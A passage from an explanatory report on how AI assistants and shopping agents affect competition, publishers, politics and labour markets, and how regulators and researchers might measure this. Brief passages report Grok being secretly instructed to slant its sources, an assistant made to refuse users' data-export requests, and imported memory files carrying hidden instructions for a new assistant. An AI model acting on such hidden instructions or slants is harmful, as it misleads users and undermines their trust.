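Some steering had no obvious commercial motive. ChatGPT often translated French questions into English before searching, which led it to more English-language sites. It also drew on a narrower range of sources for some subjects than others, citing 42 different sites for 100 questions about transport and 152 for 50 questions about hotels.

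The authority warns that these results are not statistically significant. It also accessed the assistants through their developer interfaces (APIs), and the ordinary apps may behave differently. The experiment recorded where the assistants looked, but not whether they recommended good products.

The authority's six recommendations rely mostly on existing law. If new problems require more, it prefers guidelines to legislation, and EU rules to French ones. It especially wants competition authorities to watch large technology companies' stakes in rival assistants, whether people can really replace a built-in assistant, and what determines an agent's rankings. It also calls for fair access to the cloud marketplaces that distribute AI models, better information for users, data that users can take with them, and open standards for shopping agents.

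### Current disputes

#### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms in October 2025 to exclude general-purpose chatbots that compete with Meta AI. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. Meta then offered its rivals access for a fee. On 9 June 2026, the Commission issued an emergency order requiring Meta to restore free access within five working days. It was the Commission's first such order since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026).

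Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It argued that other European businesses would be subsidising OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said Meta's fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors", but gave no details. The order applies until the investigation ends or June 2029, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it doesn't comply.

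The Commission published the full decision in October. It rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The exclusion and the fee are facts, but the claim that they broke EU law remains an allegation, because an emergency order requires only a preliminary finding and a risk of serious harm.

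#### Amazon and outside shopping agents

Amazon has blocked agents made by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity from its shop. In October 2025, it demanded that Perplexity stop its Comet browser from shopping on Amazon for users, and later sued. Amazon alleges that the agent disguised itself, and says it needs to be able to identify agents to protect customers' data. Perplexity replies that Amazon wants to protect its advertising income, which depends on people looking at its pages.

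On 9 March 2026, a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in a case brought by Amazon. The injunction means the judge thought Amazon was likely to win, but it doesn't settle the case. The injunction was on hold in July while Perplexity appealed. FitzGerald (2026) argues in *The Corner Newsletter* that the case could help determine the future of the market for agents.

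Keeping other agents out could also protect Amazon's own shopping agent. The dispute shows the limits of an assistant provider's power, since a shop as large as Amazon can turn agents away and keep most of its customers, though a small shop probably can't.

#### Google, search and publishers

In August 2024, the US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default. The remedies he ordered in September 2025 also cover assistants, although he did not find that Google had done anything illegal with its own assistant, Gemini. Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute the Gemini app, and it must share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and cited competition from AI chatbots as a reason for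 caution. Google appealed in January 2026.

The EU is attempting something similar through its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on large platforms that the Commission has named as gatekeepers. In April 2026, the Commission proposed that Google share search data with AI chatbots as well as other search engines. This procedure spells out what the law requires and does not accuse Google of an offence. In June, the Commission took the preliminary view that the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft should also count as gatekeepers.

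Publishers also complain that they cannot keep their articles out of Google's AI features without becoming less visible in its search results. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* describes the same problem. Google has since begun to test ways for publishers to opt out. The Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in December 2025, and a note from Luiss, a university in Rome, mentions a further request for the Commission to act on Google's AI summaries. The dispute is about whether Google abused its position, since nobody disputes that it uses the articles.

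A dominant provider could also push down what it pays for articles. If four assistants each have a quarter of users, a newspaper that rejects a poor offer from one of them can still reach the other three quarters. If one assistant has all the users, the newspaper has to accept the offer or disappear from assistants' answers.

#### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. It first charged advertisers $60 per thousand views, but by April the price had fallen to $25. It also sells ads for $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI says that a separate system selects the ads and that the ads do not influence answers, and the Autorité de la concurrence reports no evidence to the contrary.

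EU law requires platforms to label advertising clearly. Labels may work less well for a format, still in testing, in which users click an ad to start chatting with the advertiser. Some companies told the authority that users might mistake the advertiser's sales talk for the assistant's own advice.

Commissions may be a stronger temptation than ads. At $25 per thousand views, one ad view earns 2.5 cents. A 5% commission on a $200 purchase would earn $10, as much as 400 views. The provider would earn the commission only if the user bought something, and would earn more if the purchase was expensive.

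### What each remedy would cost

#### Portable memory

If users could take their history and preferences to another assistant, a provider that steered them badly would lose them sooner. Anthropic has promoted a simple way to do this since March 2026. Users paste a prepared request into the old assistant, asking for the information it has about them, and then paste the reply into Claude. Google introduced a similar tool for Gemini in France a few weeks later. But the old provider can instruct its assistant to refuse such requests, and the tools don't keep two assistants up to date for someone who uses both.

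Portability also creates privacy and security risks. A file with everything an assistant has learned about someone may reveal their debts, illnesses and family quarrels. A fraudster who persuaded the user to export it would get all of this at once. The file may also contain details about friends who never agreed to share them. A file from an untrustworthy source could contain hidden instructions for the new assistant.

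#### Open access for rival agents

An assistant that comes with a phone or an office program can often reach files and messages that outside assistants can't. Regulators could require equal access, as the Commission has done for WhatsApp. But each additional agent that can read someone's email is another target for attackers. One company told the French authority that controlling what agents may do on a user's behalf is far from solved. Platforms also pay for the traffic, and if a rule made access free, their other customers would bear that cost.

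A related proposal, *AI Neutrality* (2026), would require companies that sell access to their models to treat outside apps fairly, much as supporters of net neutrality want internet providers to treat websites. This could stop a provider from giving a rival shopping agent a slower model than its own agent uses. However, a provider may have good reasons to treat customers differently, such as a shortage of computing power or signs of misuse, and a regulator would have to tell these apart from excuses.

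#### Choice screens

Phone makers could ask owners to pick an assistant instead of preselecting one. This would take users only a moment, but experience with search engines suggests it wouldn't change much. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues made Google users choose a search engine, and Microsoft Bing's share rose by just 1.1 percentage points. When they paid people to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep using it. A free trial of a rival assistant might therefore do more for competition than a menu. A menu would also favour names people already know, above all ChatGPT.

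#### A duty of loyalty

*Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report by Sally Hubbard for the anti-monopoly campaign group Open Markets Institute, proposes that agents should have to work for their users, or that users should at least understand when they don't. The stricter rule would bar Anna's agent from choosing the £206 cleaner to earn a commission, while the weaker one would require it to tell her about the commission.

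An agent's loyalty is easy to check when two shops sell the same cleaner at different prices, but much harder to check when the more expensive of two cleaners is quieter and has a longer guarantee. Auditors would need to see many real purchases, which are private, or send in test shoppers. Providers that lost their commissions might also charge users more. A perfectly loyal agent can still harm other people, as the agents of the hundred households looking for a flat did.

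### Whether to act before anyone dominates

In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, George Colville (2026) of the Open Markets Institute calls for acting soon. He argues that providers want a single agent to handle people's shopping, travel, news and messages. Large technology companies can connect their agents to products people already use. Colville counts 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft. Once users are locked in, a provider could charge sellers excessive commissions, favour those that pay, and use personal data to help set individual prices.

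Colville accepts that these risks are lower where users can easily change agents. The argument therefore depends on how strongly personal agents lock people in, which nobody has measured because the products are too new. Waiting for that evidence risks getting it too late to act on it. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, writes that supporters of intervention see a repeat of the early internet, when a hands-off approach let a few companies take over important markets. Opponents fear that antitrust action would slow innovation.

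Early rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. If complying with a rule costs $20 million a year, a company with a billion users pays 2 cents per user, while one with a million pays $20. The French authority notes that several companies complained of such costs. There is also some evidence from privacy law. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the EU's data protection rules took effect. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose 17%.

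Rules can also target the wrong company. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, from ICLE, a research centre that is often sceptical of regulation, points out that lawmakers did not have AI in mind when they wrote the DMA and that the law could soon be out of date. Google and Meta are gatekeepers under the DMA, but ChatGPT has more users than either company's assistant. Stopping Google from building Gemini into Android would help small newcomers, but it would also shield ChatGPT from one of its strongest challengers.

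These objections apply much more to rules for every assistant than to orders against one company. The WhatsApp order puts almost all of its costs on Meta and gives small rivals a way to reach users. If the order turns out to be a mistake, the Commission can lift it. It would be much harder to undo a merger or to win back users who had spent years training an agent.

### Political information

Colville also argues that whoever controls the main assistants could shape what people know about politics. Two incidents involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, clearly show that such control is possible. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In July 2025, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes looked up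 Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects.

Users caught both cases quickly, partly because Grok revealed its instructions or its searches. If a provider hid these better, a slant might go unnoticed for longer. In experiments, hidden instructions to a chatbot have shifted users' opinions, but the effect was tiny when the chatbot had to bring up the subject itself. No study has shown that a provider changed the result of an election.

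A provider could also influence an election by reminding only some people to vote, without changing anyone's mind. Facebook showed a voting message to about 60 million Americans on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) estimated that the message led to about 340,000 more votes. Facebook did not choose recipients by party, but a company that knew its users' politics could do so.

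An assistant would probably have a smaller effect with the same message. About 280,000 of those votes came from people influenced by friends who had seen the message, and assistants don't connect their users in this way. That leaves about 60,000 votes, or one for every thousand people who saw the message. But a personal agent could also fill in the form for a postal vote and send it off. A provider could help one party without lying to anyone by offering this only to that party's supporters.

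## How effects on a whole society can be measured

Researchers usually test a product by giving it to some people at random and comparing them with people who did not get it. This works well for a headache pill, because one person's pill does not affect anyone else's headache. The same test can be misleading for AI assistants, because the people without one may be worse off than if nobody had one.

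Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs. An assistant that improves applications makes its users 2⅓ times as likely to get a job as applicants without it, but there are still only 20 jobs.

| Applicants with the assistant | Chance with it | Chance without it | Difference | People hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% | – | 20 |
| 25 | 35% | 15% | 20 points | 20 |
| 50 | 28% | 12% | 16 points | 20 |
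| 75 | 23% | 10% | 13 points | 20 |
| 100 | 20% | – | – | 20 |

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and a trial gives an AI assistant to 50 of them at random. The trial finds that 28% of the users get a job, compared with 12% of the rest. Of that 16-point difference, only 8 points are a gain for the users, whose chance was 20% before. The other 8 are a loss for the applicants without the assistant. If all 100 had it, nobody would gain anything. A larger trial would only measure the misleading 16 points more precisely.

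The loss to the other applicants is a spillover, an effect on untreated people of treating others in a study. Spillovers can also be positive. If users tell their neighbours the right voting deadline, the neighbours also benefit, so comparing users with non-users understates what the assistant does for the town. In either case, researchers also need to look at places where nobody has the assistant.

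### Varying how many people get help

Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, tested a French programme that offered intensive job counselling to young graduates without stable work. The trial covered 235 local job markets in ten regions. The researchers first drew lots to set the share of eligible job seekers in each market who would get an offer (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then drew lots again to choose who got one.

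J-PAL, a research network to which the five researchers belong, summarises the results. After eight months, job seekers with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than those without one in the same area. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have it than job seekers in areas where nobody got an offer. An ordinary trial would have shown a gain of 2.5 points, but the gain over areas where nobody got an offer was only about 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. After twelve months, job seekers with an offer no longer had a lead even over those without one in the same area.

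Displacement was worst where many graduates competed for few jobs. In the most competitive markets, people without an offer were 7.7 points behind those in untouched areas.

These estimates are rough. Taken literally, they imply that employment among all of an area's job seekers fell by about 0.85 percentage points if half of them got an offer. Counselling is unlikely to destroy jobs, so part of this fall is probably chance. In slides with the same title, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) estimated that the programme found about two jobs for every one it displaced. They also noted that the graduates may have taken jobs from older or less educated people, whom the study did not follow.

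The Tokyo researchers used a small version of this design by putting 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 agents among 20 drivers. Nobody appears to have tried it with assistants in real towns or firms. A provider could offer free personal agents to different shares of adults in different towns, then record how long everyone there takes to find a flat, including people without an agent.

Such a study would need many towns. Suppose the share of people who find a flat within a month normally varies between towns with a standard deviation of 5 points. If 10 towns got agents and 10 did not, the effect would have to be about 4.5 points to stand out from chance, even if each town had a million people. With 235 towns split about evenly, an effect of 1.3 points would be enough.

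A comparison between towns would also miss effects that reach every town. For example, if assistants keep readers away from Wikipedia and its articles get worse, people in every town are left with the worse articles.

### Bans, outages and launches

Occasionally a whole country loses access to an assistant at once. At the end of March 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to make ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about a month.

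In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by tracking the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Italy. For example, if output fell by 30% in Italy and by 10% elsewhere because of a holiday, the method would attribute 20 percentage points to the ban.

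A study of Italy's ChatGPT ban found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Italians also used tools to bypass internet blocks more often, so some of the recovery may have come from people regaining access to ChatGPT. Later analyses of GitHub activity during the ban found much smaller effects or no systematic effect.

Washington University in St. Louis (2023) describes a working paper on how the ban changed the relative stock market values of Italian firms. Share prices can reflect effects that no individual programmer would notice, but relative values have the same weakness as the trial with 100 applicants. If one firm loses customers to another, the gap between their values widens by more than either firm's gain or loss, while their combined value may not change.

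A study of a nationwide ban can capture displacement within the country if it measures the national total. It works badly for slow effects, because a month is too short for newspapers to close or for volunteers to stop writing articles. Losing an assistant also differs from never having had one, because people may have arranged their work around it.

Outages are even shorter, but they happen more often and come without warning. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2024), Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that share trading volume fell while ChatGPT was down. This is an effect on a whole market, but it does not show whether investors as a group were better or worse off.

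Staggered launches give researchers more time to compare places with and without a product. Google's delay in bringing AI Overviews to the European Union, for example, let researchers estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost. Muse reached Britain eleven weeks after the United States, so a booking platform operating in both countries could check whether cancellations rose first in New York and then in London. But companies often choose to launch where they expect the most demand, and something else may change there at the same time. Muse's British launch, for instance, came at about the start of the Christmas season.

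### What providers would have to release

Outside audits can measure how often an assistant gives false answers, but not how many people received those answers or what they would have read otherwise. Simulations let researchers choose what share of people use an assistant and observe everyone, but a formula or a language model determines how the simulated people behave.

Providers know much more about real use. Anthropic, for example, could count how many of its users' conversations concerned the midterm elections. But a provider decides for itself what to publish, and its records leave out the diner who couldn't get a table. Researchers would have to combine the provider's data with records from restaurants, employers or websites. Most of what they need does not involve reading anybody's conversations:

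- the number of active users in each area, week by week;
- the dates and places of launches, outages and model updates;
- the number of calls, booking attempts, purchases and cancellations that agents make in each area;
- how often the assistant recommends each seller or cites each website, and how often users click through;
- how often different users get the same answer to the same request.

The first two would let outsiders repeat the Italian comparison for every outage and launch. The last would measure monoculture directly. Figures for small groups could still reveal what individuals do, so a provider might have to leave out any group of fewer than, say, 100 people. Figures on sales and recommendations are also valuable to competitors, who should not get them in detail.

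EU law already allows some requests of this kind. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign and research group, made one of the first in October 2025 and describes it in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* It asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many only read the AI Overview. The rule behind the request was supposed to apply from February 2024 but took effect 20 months late, and Google's traffic to publishers kept changing in the meantime.

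### Who has to look for these effects

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* sets out which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The legal definition requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models and able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

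This sense of "systemic" is much narrower than the everyday one. A hundred agents running on a small, cheap model can do harm by writing to every landlord in town.

Providers can meet their duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires them to always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers strategic attempts to change what large populations believe or do, so it could include a hidden political slant but not an unintentional error about a voting deadline.

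Providers must also look for other systemic risks. The chapter gives examples to consider, but a risk counts only if it meets the legal definition. Three harms that assistants can cause are hard to fit in:

- *Congestion.* The examples do not include it. The chapter lists "mis-coordination or conflict" between AI systems, and collusion between them, as possible sources of a systemic risk. But a flood of restaurant bookings would rarely qualify, because it does not depend on advanced capabilities. A flood that blocked emergency calls would have a better chance, since critical infrastructure is among the examples. *Recital 110*, a passage in the Act's preamble, also mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city.
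- *Loss of sources.* The examples include freedom of information, democratic processes and false content, but not the income of newspapers or the survival of forums. A provider could include such losses. It could also argue that they come from how many people use the assistant, and not from what its model can do.
- *Market power.* "Concentration of power" and economic security are among the examples, so this has the strongest claim of the three. But a company can dominate through phones, contracts and habits while its model is no better than its rivals', and the definition would then probably exclude it.

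None of the three risks clearly fits the Act's definition of systemic risk, and the provider is the first to judge whether they do. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter want a narrow reading. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties under the chapter, and asked the Commission to limit those duties to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The chapter applies to providers of models, not to AI systems as such, so a start-up that builds an agent on another company's model normally has no duties under it.

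The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to covering the loss of sources. The systemic risks it lists depend on a service's design and use and do not require advanced capabilities. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing risks, including those to elections, public security, fundamental rights and users' well-being.

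Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Digital Services Act (DSA) also names media pluralism. They argue that OpenAI should therefore assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. It is still unclear how far the duty extends to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there.

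Regulators have begun to apply the same law to Google. In April 2026, Italy's communications authority asked the Commission to assess whether Google's AI search features harm publishers and media pluralism (Reuters, *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools*, 2026).

The designation also lets approved researchers request internal data from OpenAI, as AlgorithmWatch did from Google. But each request must relate to a risk covered by the DSA, so a researcher who wanted to know how agents affect restaurant bookings would first have to connect this to one of those risks. Competition authorities can investigate market power under their own laws, but nobody has a clear duty to measure congestion.

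### Whether evaluators still look mainly at the model

In 2024, Gabriel and colleagues called evaluators' focus on the model an "evaluation gap". Since then, no one seems to have counted how many evaluations cover more than the model, so it is hard to say exactly how much has changed.

The best recent evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' review of assistants that involve people other than their user, which covers research up to September 2026. They found that much of the work on assistants still treats one user and one assistant as the basic unit. Of the papers from their database search that they read in full, 113 dealt with a suitable assistant and at least one person besides the user. In 65 of those, they found no adequately supported link to a risk. Even the papers that passed could rely on argument alone, and many of the settings were families or small groups.

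Outside researchers have measured more of these effects since 2024, including clicks lost to AI summaries, Wikipedia's loss of readers and congestion among agents. The biggest gap is in field studies of how personal agents affect people who don't have one, which is unsurprising because these products are a few months old.

Companies' formal duties have changed less. The Code of Practice requires providers to monitor a model's effects after release, and suggests talking to affected groups and supporting independent studies. Providers must also describe to the EU's AI Office how people use the model. The Code guarantees outside evaluators free access to the model, its step-by-step reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards. An evaluator could use this access to test how well an agent writes to landlords, but would still need to ask landlords how many letters they receive.
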